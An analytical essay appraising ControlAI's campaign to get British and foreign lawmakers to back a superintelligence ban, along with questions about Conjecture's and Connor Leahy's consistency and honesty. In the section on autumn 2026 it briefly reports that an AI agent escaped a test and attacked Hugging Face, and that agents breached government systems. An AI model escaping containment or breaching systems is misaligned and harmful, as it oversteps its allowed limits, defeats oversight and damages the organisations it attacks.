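ControlAI has persuaded well over a hundred British politicians to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, and dozens to call for a ban on superintelligence. No country has yet passed such a ban. The campaign's influence is harder to judge, because developments in AI also gave politicians much more to worry about over the same period.

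### The signatures

ControlAI started asking British parliamentarians for support in September 2024. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 126 to politicians and 14 only to their staff. She met members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

ControlAI asks the politicians it meets to sign a three-part statement. The first part says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second says that specialised AI benefits growth, innovation and public services, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls for Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation.

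LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out that this promise came from the Labour Party's election manifesto. A Labour MP who signed was therefore asking the government to do what it had already promised. The mention of extinction took more courage, but on that point the statement only repeats what others have said, and signatories don't have to say how likely they think it is.

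By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, according to lgonza and a co-author's evaluation of the campaign on the EA Forum. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster, about half of them in each house. The signatories in the Commons made up roughly 7% of the 650 MPs.

García Martínez describes slow early progress, steady growth from about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, and then accelerating growth as politicians told one another about the campaign. The signature counts do not show this acceleration. ControlAI passed 100 signatures in December 2025, about 15 months after it began, an average of nearly seven a month. It gained at most 25 in the next five months, or five a month. Other signs of support increased that winter, though, as MPs called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles, and peers repeatedly questioned ministers.

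About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign signed after the meeting. This rate is high, but politicians who agreed to meet were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation. ControlAI had held about 160 meetings by May, which would account for about 78 signatures at that rate, so some 47 politicians probably signed another way, such as by email or before their meeting started. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures.

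Supporters also want different things. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Baroness Berger leads the campaign in Parliament. She told Ahmed that success would mean both official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. ControlAI can work with her on the first aim, but the second could add another competitor to the race it wants to stop.

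### Two debates in the House of Lords

In January 2026 the Lords held two short debates on superintelligence, in which peers questioned a minister but did not vote. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that Lord Fairfax opened the first on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to acknowledge the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban. Baroness Ritchie said she had learned from ControlAI's briefings that no technical solution was in sight. Baroness Foster told the Lords that developers grow AI systems, a central point of *The Compendium*.

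Lord Leong replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point where people use it. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this let the developers of general AI escape regulation. Leong answered that AI has many layers, from data centres to finished products, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

Lord Hunt, who also thanked ControlAI, opened the debate on 29 January by asking about an international moratorium. Hansard (2026) records strong support from Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford, but several peers had doubts. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States under President Trump was more likely to obstruct it than to join. After talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data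 science and AI, Lord Tarassenko concluded that no one could enforce a moratorium. Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

According to Hansard, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, would not speculate about new laws. She pointed instead to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and to £15 million for alignment research. Leong had cited the same tests and funding three weeks earlier. The debates had made ministers explain their policy in public but had not yet changed it.

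### An amendment and a bill

The campaign then turned to proposing laws. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed the statement, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He and ControlAI worked on it together, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored it.

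lgonza calls this the first time Parliament had considered binding powers against catastrophic AI risk, but an MP can table an amendment without Parliament ever discussing it. The Commons had not considered this one by 3 June, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. When the government described the bill's main measures on 30 November, it did not mention an emergency shutdown power.

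On 8 September, Sobel introduced a much stronger measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It defines superintelligence by the danger it poses rather than its intelligence, and would ban AI that could seriously damage British security by making human authorities ineffective. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that the bill would create new criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment. It would also restrict the technologies that lead to superintelligence and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

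This is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP rather than the government. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that such bills have little chance of becoming law and that MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and leaves these bills only a few Fridays each session. MPs who do well in an annual ballot get the best places on those days. Sobel instead used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP argue for a new law for ten minutes but gives the bill no priority afterwards. If other bills fill the day, a single MP can stop an undebated one by calling out "object". A bill that is debated must still pass several more stages in both houses, and it can easily run out of time unless the government helps.

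The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the debate on its general principles, for 13 November, but the government had already said in September that it did not support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September. They asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek an international agreement.

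That letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because its signatories endorsed a specific law that would prohibit superintelligence. It had about three-quarters as many signatories as the milder statement had among Westminster politicians by May, though the two lists may include different people. ControlAI's decision to begin with an easier request seems to have worked.

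### What the government has offered instead

In September the government was considering other measures on AI, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. A month later, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should address.

Burnham gave a fuller answer to a committee of MPs on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his proposal for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that Britain would seek during its G20 presidency. Countries would agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check their work, and that AI must serve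 the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also set up and chairs a Cabinet committee on AI.

This is a considerable change from January, when ministers mostly described the work of existing regulators. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, one of the dangers ControlAI had been briefing politicians about. But the compact relies on disclosure and inspection. Unlike ControlAI's proposals, it sets no limit on how capable AI may become.

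### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has repeated the approach abroad with very few staff. Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reported in March that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers, including over 100 in Canada and Germany, where it had one employee in each country.

The clearest result outside Britain is a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament. Miotti, Leahy and a colleague from ControlAI testified, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and the researcher David Krueger. Miotti credits ControlAI's work for the hearings. This is the organisation's own account, but it is plausible because its Canadian employee had met many lawmakers shortly before. Hearings put evidence on the public record but do not commit lawmakers to passing legislation.

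In the United States, the campaign used the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time employees to brief 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over roughly nine months. That is about a sixth of all congressional offices, though staff may not tell the member about a briefing. Members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but that does not establish that it was behind either proposal.

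### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author concluded that ControlAI's work in the British Parliament was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns they had found in recent British politics. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The two disclosed all this and invited criticism.

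They compared how many supporters each campaign gained, how long this took, how many staff it had, how much it asked of supporters and how familiar its cause already was.

| Campaign and year it began | What supporters did | Support gained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | Signed a statement on powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | About 5½ years |
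| People's Pledge, 2011 | Backed a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | Joined a group with broad principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 | About 3 years |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign, 2025 | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months |
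| Greenpeace Climate Vote, 2023 | Pledged their votes | 223,737 voters | About 12 months |
| Results UK, 1986 | Joined cross-party groups | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years |
| The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth, 2005 | Signed a parliamentary motion | 412 MPs | 3½ years |

Zero Hour is the closest match to ControlAI's campaign. It gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI gained 94 a year by lgonza's figures. But lgonza's figures include devolved politicians, whom Zero Hour's total leaves out, and start in December 2024, three months after García Martínez says the briefings began. Counting from the start of the briefings, ControlAI signed up 93 MPs and peers in 20 months, or about 56 a year. That is still faster than Zero Hour, but Zero Hour's rate is an average over more than five years, and a campaign may run short of easily persuaded politicians well before five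 years have passed.

The People's Pledge recruited MPs faster, signing up 87 in a year, while ControlAI recruited about 47 in 16 to 20 months. The Pledge had large advantages. A wealthy Labour donor chaired it, Boris Johnson signed within ten days, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and a subject that few politicians had heard of. When it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

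lgonza also reports that ControlAI reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians. This appears to divide all 125 signatures by the membership of the Commons and Lords alone. With the devolved legislatures included in both numbers, the share is about 7%.

The claim about cost is less well supported. lgonza judges that more money for ControlAI's work with lawmakers would probably be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, but gives no figure for what the campaign spent. Miotti writes only that its budget was small compared with the scale of the problem. About three people worked directly on the British Parliament for 16 months, which comes to roughly 31 signatures per person per year. Counting the whole team of 9 to 15 lowers this to between 6 and 10. The true figure lies between these two estimates, because some of the others worked on different countries and some helped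 to win British signatures through the press and the email tools.

Even an exact cost per signature would not show how much the campaign reduces the risk. That depends on how likely a signature is to lead to a law, and how likely a law is to lead to a worldwide ban. The Big Ask got much further towards a law. A climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after that campaign began and became law in 2008. But The Big Ask had well over a hundred staff and some 200,000 people writing to their MPs, and the public already knew about the subject.

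lgonza's figures on lobbying suggest one reason ControlAI has more support than influence. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings on AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. The two efforts had different targets, as lgonza acknowledges, because companies concentrate on ministers and ControlAI on ordinary MPs and peers. But ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time, so a campaign can win over many backbenchers without getting its bill any closer to becoming law.

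### Who can take credit for the change of mood

ControlAI deserves credit for most of the signatures and for drafting the bill. It can also claim much of the credit for the two Lords debates, since the peers who opened them thanked it by name. García Martínez acknowledges that other things helped even at this stage, including sexualised deepfakes, which made some politicians doubt that existing laws were adequate.

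The public alarm of autumn 2026 owed much more to events than to the campaign. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Agents also breached government systems in Australia and the United States. Then the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

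Burnham's government also had other reasons to act. Its November announcement mentions advice from the AI Security Institute, conversations with the heads of AI companies, and an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham thought AI tools had made possible. It does not mention ControlAI, although governments seldom credit campaigners. ControlAI may have had some influence, since it had briefed the prime minister's office at some point before May. But the announcement is easy to explain without that influence, and the policy is not the one ControlAI asked for.

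The campaign's most likely contribution was early preparation. By the time politicians were reading about Coxon, ControlAI had already drafted a ban, found an MP to introduce it, and identified dozens of others who might support it. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, one of ControlAI's signatories, secured the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main chamber of the Commons, for 19 November. In *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, Davies (2026) quotes him citing both the agent incidents and the engineer who had left Anthropic. MPs would probably have raised these events without ControlAI, but they would have been less likely to have a detailed bill to support within days.

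In a country where it has just started, ControlAI could measure its effect better by inviting a random half of the lawmakers to briefings right away and the rest six months later. If the first half spoke about superintelligence or backed new laws much more often in those six months, the news could not explain the difference, because both halves would have read it. Lawmakers talk to one another, so the test would miss some of the effect, but it would be much more informative than comparing ControlAI's campaign with campaigns about other subjects in other decades.

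### The charge of alarmism

People criticized this style of campaigning before ControlAI began its work in Parliament. In June 2023, anonymous critics called Conjecture's outreach to policymakers alarmist and complained that the company acted alone and could damage other safety groups' access to officials. Readers can check the public messages themselves, but the critics' claims about private dealings that came from anonymous sources remain unverified.

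Some politicians think the danger is exaggerated or far away. According to Westminster Brief, one peer told the Lords that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and wanted ministers to concentrate on helping small British AI companies. Baroness Bennett complained of a great deal of hype, though she also worried about relying on AI during power cuts and other emergencies.

When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". García Martínez kept the word because leading AI scientists use it, and because she thinks campaigners who soften a message to please politicians lose their trust. The signatures proved the prediction wrong. Hubinger's post has since made it harder to call the word alarmist, because it shows that a senior researcher at a leading AI company takes the possibility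 of extinction seriously.

A warning can be alarmist if it claims more certainty than the evidence supports. García Martínez writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". *The Compendium*, which Leahy co-wrote, is more careful. A politician who hears the stronger claim may conclude that more research is pointless.

Figures can also become more frightening as people repeat them. Lord Fairfax told the Lords that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at between 10% and 25%. Axios reports Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. ControlAI helped Fairfax with his speech, though nothing shows who supplied that line. Mistakes like this matter for the campaign because a minister who finds one figure wrong has a reason to doubt the others.

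### Acting alone, and other groups' access

A serious argument supports the worry about acting alone. Suppose ten groups are each deciding whether to issue a dramatic public warning that would do more harm than good. If each independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this and going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Groups that share the consequences therefore have reason to consult one another before doing something the others cannot undo.

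But if every group needed the others' agreement, the most cautious could keep all of them silent. García Martínez's experience suggests that silence also did harm, since many of the politicians she met had never heard of the problem. Meanwhile, companies were lobbying without waiting for anyone's agreement. She cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in the United States in 2024.

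ControlAI is no longer simply working alone, since the Canadian hearings included people from several other organisations. Most of them already favoured strong limits on AI, however, so their presence does not show that ControlAI consults groups that prefer a gentler approach. Those groups have the most to lose if its campaign goes wrong.

Those groups might lose access if officials came to associate all AI safety work with demands for a ban. The debate of 29 January offers some evidence against this. Tarassenko rejected a moratorium, but he asked for a consultation on regulating general AI and on whether the law should force companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute. He also supported Baroness Harding's idea of a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, modelled on the one that shaped Britain's rules on embryo research in the 1980s. ControlAI's supporters had created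 an occasion for more moderate proposals, whose proponents could present themselves as the practical alternative.

Burnham's reliance on the AI Security Institute also suggests that technical experts have kept their access to government. It is weaker evidence about small charities and research groups, which have no official role and may find it harder to get a meeting. Evidence that ControlAI had harmed these groups would have to come from officials who stopped meeting them because of its campaign, or from groups that could show they were invited less often after it began.

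## Whether the research, the business and the campaign were consistent

Between 2019 and 2026 Leahy released open language models, ran a company that sold AI software, and campaigned to stop the development of superintelligence. Critics of one activity have often cited another as evidence that he did not mean what he said. Whether that is fair depends partly on timing. People are inconsistent if they hold two incompatible positions at once, or if they demand of others what they do not do themselves. But if they change their minds because of new evidence or a better argument, that is no reason to distrust the new position.

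### A slow method and a short deadline

In *Cognitive Emulation*, Leahy and Alfour called their method a slower path to AGI, although they feared that someone would soon build a dangerous one. One reader replied that they would have needed to start seven years earlier. It seems pointless to begin research that will take longer than the time you think is left.

The best reply is that research and a ban are both necessary. Without a ban, somebody would probably build the dangerous system before the research was finished. But a ban could end with people knowing no more about building safe AI than when it began if nobody did the research in the meantime.

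To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers have a 30% chance of producing a usable bounded system if governments impose a long delay, and a 2% chance if they do not. If *p* is the probability of a long delay, the overall chance of success is 0.30*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*).

| Probability of a long delay | Overall chance if delay raises success to 30% | Overall chance if delay leaves success at 2% |
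|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% + 1.8% = 4.8% | 2% |
| 30% | 9% + 1.4% = 10.4% | 2% |

A campaign that makes a long delay three times as likely therefore more than doubles the chance of a usable system. It also makes better research more valuable. Raising the chance of a usable system given a long delay from 30% to 40% adds one percentage point to the overall chance when the delay is 10% likely, and three points when it is 30% likely.

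Campaigning takes people away from research, but in this example it could take many and still be worthwhile. If campaigning raised the probability of delay from 10% to 30%, the chance of success after a delay could fall from 30% to about 11% before the overall chance of success dropped back to 4.8%.

The benefit disappears if delay does not raise the chance of success. That could happen if the design cannot work however long researchers have, if nobody funds research during the ban, or if the ban forbids experiments the researchers need. A ban might still be worth having because it postpones the danger, but it would no longer justify this research. The defence depends on the 30% figure, and Conjecture never published results that would help outsiders judge whether 30% or 3% was the better estimate.

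Leahy and Alfour did not give this defence in their February 2023 proposal, which did not mention needing a ban first. One reader asked whether the plan was to get lawmakers to prohibit end-to-end systems. Miotti and his co-authors came closer to answering in October by conceding that safer designs could not compete with black boxes. By December 2024, Leahy and Alfour's roadmap assumed that humanity would choose not to go straight to superintelligence.

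*My guess at Conjecture's vision*, a post from February 2024, connects the research, the business and the campaign more fully. LessWrong credits it to Alexandre Variengien, who interned at Conjecture in the summer of 2023 and left that August. He was trying to present the leaders' case as they might themselves, and did not necessarily agree with it. Conjecture staff commented on a draft and encouraged him to publish it, but it was still his guess and not a company statement.

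When Variengien arrived, people told him that Conjecture was pursuing cognitive emulation, but what he saw did not match, and he concluded that the research was one part of a larger plan. In his account, AI companies had made a future seem normal in which they build ever larger black boxes and add safety measures afterwards, and most safety researchers accepted this. These researchers looked for methods with a low "alignment tax", meaning little extra cost or loss of performance, because companies would ignore methods with a high one.

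Cognitive emulation did not have to meet that condition. Variengien thought the plan assumed that its builders could control how advanced AI was made, and that governments would stop anyone from building a cheaper but dangerous alternative. A reader objected that some developers would continue with black boxes and overtake everyone else. Variengien answered that the plan relied on international enforcement to prevent this.

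He also thought the research could help the campaign. Conjecture wanted to show people that they could choose a different kind of AI, and a working example would make that choice easier to imagine. The near-term goal was therefore only to demonstrate that developers could bound a system. Later, they could move more of its reasoning into small, checkable steps and gradually replace its large language model with smaller ones. This makes the slow pace less of a problem, but the campaign still needed a demonstration, and Conjecture never published one.

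One person later recalled asking Leahy at a 2023 conference why Conjecture was interested in cognitive emulation, and being told that the company was not seriously invested in it. The person admitted that they might have misremembered, but the account fits Conjecture's later statement that it was unsure about the approach until early 2024. If the account is accurate, Conjecture overstated its commitment when it announced a single unifying agenda. Pursuing slow research and a ban together would still have been reasonable.

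Since joining ControlAI in March 2026, Leahy has campaigned for a delay in developing superintelligence, but he no longer runs a company that could use the extra time. By his own side's reasoning, the value of his campaign now depends partly on what other researchers, such as those at LawZero, would do with it.

### Selling AI while asking governments to stop it

ControlAI asks governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which would still let companies sell many kinds of AI. Verbalize, Conjecture's transcription service, was the kind of narrow product the campaigners wanted to allow. If Conjecture's leaders were right that market demand did not drive the race, a small firm could sell transcription without speeding up the race much.

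Conjecture's own language models are a harder case. The company did not publish their sizes, but the treaty Miotti and Wasil drafted set its lower limit at only 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. One Nvidia A100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed would reach that in about 2,200 hours, costing several thousand dollars at a rental price of $2 an hour. A model that Conjecture could reasonably call state of the art would almost certainly have exceeded the limit, so the campaigners were proposing rules that would probably have applied to Conjecture's own work.

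That is not hypocritical. A factory owner can ask for stricter pollution laws while obeying the current ones, since closing one factory would do little about pollution from the others. But Leahy was less willing to accept this excuse from AI companies. Buteau summarises him as arguing that competitive incentives do not remove personal responsibility, and that the people building dangerous AI can choose to stop. By that standard, Conjecture had to show that its work was safe enough, and could not defend it by pointing to competitors.

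Verbalize was easy to reconcile with the campaign. Tactics ran on other companies' models, so its sales would have sent some money to the industry Leahy and Alfour wanted to restrain. This did conflict with the campaign, but only slightly, because the amount was probably tiny and buying access to an existing model is very different from training a more powerful one.

Another doubt is whether Conjecture meant to earn money at all. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (November 2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, discussed this and other complaints about the company with OliviaJ, who had worked there for about half a year. Habryka reproduced an email he had sent to Eliezer Yudkowsky that April, quoting an unnamed person who had asked a senior member of Conjecture how it would make money. The senior member reportedly answered that it had "no plan", because AGI was so close that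 investors would be dead or would no longer care before they noticed.

That would be a serious matter if Conjecture had told investors something else. But the story is second-hand, and the person who told it doubted the answer because Conjecture already had a product. The company later looked for business customers, which also suggests that it wanted revenue. The story may reflect one employee's view, or a joke that someone took seriously.

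### Leahy and open language models

Leahy's position on releasing language models changed more than once.

| Date | What Leahy or his organisation did |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Leahy announced that he had copied GPT-2, and planned to release the full model |
| July 2019 | He released the training code and some smaller models, but other people persuaded him to hold back the full one |
| November 2019 | He released the full model a week after OpenAI released its own |
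| June 2021 | He argued, as part of EleutherAI, that releasing large models would help alignment research |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX, and still hoped to match the largest GPT-3 model |
| July 2022 | Leahy published Conjecture's policy of keeping research secret by default |
| June 2023 | Conjecture's leaders said that OpenAI should not have released GPT-4 |

The 2019 model was much weaker than Leahy had first claimed, and worse than even the smallest GPT-2. He later admitted that his scoring code was faulty and that he had mixed training text with test text. The training code may have mattered more than the model, because someone with better hardware could have used it to train a stronger model.

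The best defence of the later releases is that the balance of risks and benefits changed. EleutherAI's GPT-J helped outside researchers, who used it to study how a model stores facts and how to edit them. GPT-NeoX was larger than GPT-J, but it had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3 and came out nearly two years after it. Even the anonymous critics who disliked Leahy's changes of position found his arguments for release plausible.

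Conjecture's leaders answered those critics by stressing that the releases had come before the Chinchilla paper. That paper, from March 2022, showed that developers had been making their networks too large and could get better performance from the same computing budget by training smaller networks on more text. A model of GPT-NeoX's size could therefore become much more capable than GPT-NeoX, and releasing one would carry more risk. It is consistent to support releasing the older, weaker model and oppose releasing the newer one.

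The infohazard policy was not a complete reversal either, since it mainly concerned new discoveries. A leading company learns less from a model built by known methods than from a new discovery, although the model gives everyone else a tool they did not have.

But people had warned Leahy about open models at the time, so he cannot say that all the risk was clear only in hindsight. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, turned down his application for EleutherAI because the work looked mostly like capabilities research, according to Habryka, who was involved in the decision. The fund was interested in supporting alignment research by some of the same people.

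The campaign's proposals show how far the position moved. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, fifteen times the lower limit in the treaty that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023. If such a treaty had been in force in 2021, EleutherAI would have needed to satisfy a regulator before training GPT-J, which it released to the public for free.

Leahy seems to have changed his mind, partly because the facts changed. He did not campaign against powerful open models while he was releasing them. But he could not recall the models once people had downloaded them, and someone who thinks those early models did serious harm can still hold him responsible for it.

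In 2023 the critics worried that Leahy might change his position again, especially under commercial pressure. Their worry was reasonable, because in about three years he had gone from planning a release to delaying it, then to promoting open models, and then to secrecy by default. By late 2026 he had supported tighter control for more than four years, which is better evidence of a settled view than the critics had at the time.

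ControlAI's profile of Connor Leahy still says he first became prominent by founding the group that built the first open-source language models, but it does not explain why he later turned against such releases. An explanation would help politicians who hear from him, because some of them will have to decide whether the law should allow open models.

### The honesty Leahy and Alfour asked of others

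On 24 October 2023, shortly before the British AI summit, Leahy and Alfour published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people in AI safety who privately wanted all progress towards AGI to stop. These people thought a stop was politically impossible and feared that nobody would take them seriously if they called for one, so they kept quiet about it and publicly supported weaker measures.

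Leahy and Alfour called this lying, whether or not anyone had made a false statement. In their view, people lie if they hide their beliefs in a way that will predictably mislead others. Their main example was public support for responsible scaling policies. They thought many supporters would prefer a complete stop, and they singled out Christiano for what they called "the loudest silence".

Leahy and Alfour argued on strategic grounds that staying silent makes it harder for others to be honest. Politicians and others told them that they held a minority view and that most safety researchers saw an acceptable way to continue. If many of those researchers privately agreed with Leahy and Alfour, each one who kept quiet made the next person look more extreme for speaking up. People who treat the limits of respectable opinion (the Overton window) as fixed may be helping to keep them in place.

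They wanted respected organisations to first say publicly that AGI progress should stop and that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying if it did not. Safety staff at AI companies could then repeat the message, followed by any company leaders who agreed. Once enough people had spoken out, they could organise openly against the companies that continued.

Some readers of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* thought its argument relied on too broad a definition of "lie". One compared a responsible scaling policy to a campaign for a minimum wage. Someone might prefer $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and the reader considered this honest as long as they do not conceal their preference. Another reader, in the essay's Alignment Forum discussion, doubted that people should accept its rule about what counts as lying. A follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, rejects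 the argument that a lie of omission is not really a lie.

The minimum-wage example is the better guide. Whether silence misleads listeners depends on what they would naturally assume. A researcher who calls a scaling policy a useful first step has said little about the ideal policy, but one who calls it sufficient while privately believing that only a stop would be safe has deceived people. Leahy and Alfour were right to object to the second statement, but in their essay they often treat the first as equally bad.

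ControlAI's later campaign in Britain passes the minimum-wage test, because the group openly called for a ban even while asking politicians to sign a milder statement.

### How well they followed their own rule

OliviaJ agreed with Leahy and Alfour that people who hide how worried they are make it harder for others to be honest. But OliviaJ disliked their talk of lying and cowardice, and had become more sympathetic to people in government after moving to Washington. OliviaJ had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction. The ideas also take a long time to explain, so someone with a short meeting may have good reasons to start with another topic.

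Habryka accepted that too, but objected when people asked their friends to hide their connections. He also thought that years of advice not to talk publicly about extinction had probably delayed political attention to AI by at least a year, a view close to Leahy and Alfour's. ControlAI later got politicians to sign a text containing the word "extinction", which gives that view some support, though AI was far more famous by then.

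Habryka objected that Leahy and Alfour had used the tactics they condemned. In the April 2023 email, he wrote that Alfour had asked LessWrong to delete comments criticising OpenAI. Alfour reportedly said that such public criticism made diplomacy with the company much harder. When a moderator refused the request, Alfour pressed Habryka as well.

OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different version from Conjecture, but did not say how it differed. If Habryka's account is right, Alfour tried to limit public criticism of an AI company to protect private relationships, about six months before he and Leahy published an essay attacking people for putting influence ahead of openness. He may have changed his mind in between, but the essay does not mention any such attempt. Admitting it would have made the essay more persuasive to the people they accused.

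OliviaJ also thought Conjecture often left out information knowing that this would mislead people, but gave no detailed examples in the dialogue. OliviaJ added that the company had allowed plenty of time to discuss these concerns, and that its strategy had mostly been to apply pressure from outside. The time allowed for discussion counts in Conjecture's favour, since an organisation set on suppressing criticism would be unlikely to encourage a departing employee to explain it at length.

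Readers of the dialogue gave examples from ControlAI that are easier to check. In 2023 the group's account on X showed a banner in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appeared to put the chance of AI causing human extinction at one in four. He had actually estimated a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation". The banner used the top of his range and replaced a broad category of disaster with extinction. Lord Fairfax later made much the same mistake in the House of Lords.

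ControlAI also claimed that scaling policies let companies drop their safety promises if a competitor might beat them. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic promised to consult governments first. Anthropic has since weakened the policy, but ControlAI's description was inaccurate in 2023.

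Someone who worked on the 2023 campaign defended it. They had heard doubts about Conjecture's honesty before joining and watched for signs of deception, but found that Miotti and his colleagues constantly asked whether their statements were true. This is useful evidence of the team's intentions, but the banner is better evidence of what the public saw, and under Leahy and Alfour's own rule a predictable false impression counts as a lie.

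The banner may also have discouraged the candour they wanted. Amodei had been unusually open about the danger, and ControlAI used his words against him, so other executives could conclude that it was safer to say nothing. One reader replied that people who expose everyone to such a risk should state their beliefs regardless of the consequences. They should, but the campaign also has a practical reason to quote them accurately, because it needs them to speak.

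### What the campaign's audience knew about Conjecture

In 2023 Miotti worked for both ControlAI and Conjecture, a company that stood to gain if a ban removed its competitors. Politicians and voters hearing from ControlAI had good reason to want to know this.

The connection between Conjecture and the campaign was partly public. *Taking control* named both of Miotti's employers, and people in AI safety openly discussed the link. But readers of a technical paper and regular visitors to LessWrong were a small part of the campaign's audience. Someone who saw only the banner or a short advertisement would have had to look further to learn that the campaign's leader also worked for an AI company.

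The campaign worker who defended ControlAI had wondered whether it was simply doing what Conjecture wanted, but concluded that it followed Miotti's vision and that other people at Conjecture had almost no influence unless they persuaded him. At least one of them later did shape its strategy. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, calls himself "the originator" behind ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan of 2025. The two accounts are compatible, because the worker was describing 2023 and Alfour may have persuaded Miotti to adopt the plan.

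The best reply to the charge is that the financial motive was weak. The limits the campaigners proposed would have applied to Conjecture too, and its leaders had much easier ways to sell software than seeking a worldwide treaty. They also held the same beliefs about extinction before they had a product to protect. So ControlAI was probably not a marketing operation for Conjecture.

Disclosure is still necessary. People usually want to know about a speaker's interests before deciding how much those interests matter, and Leahy and Alfour had asked others to be open even when they would lose influence by it. A short note on each campaign page naming the people who also worked for Conjecture would have met that standard with almost no effort. ControlAI now names Conjecture in Leahy's profile, and since the company is closing, a ban can no longer bring it customers.
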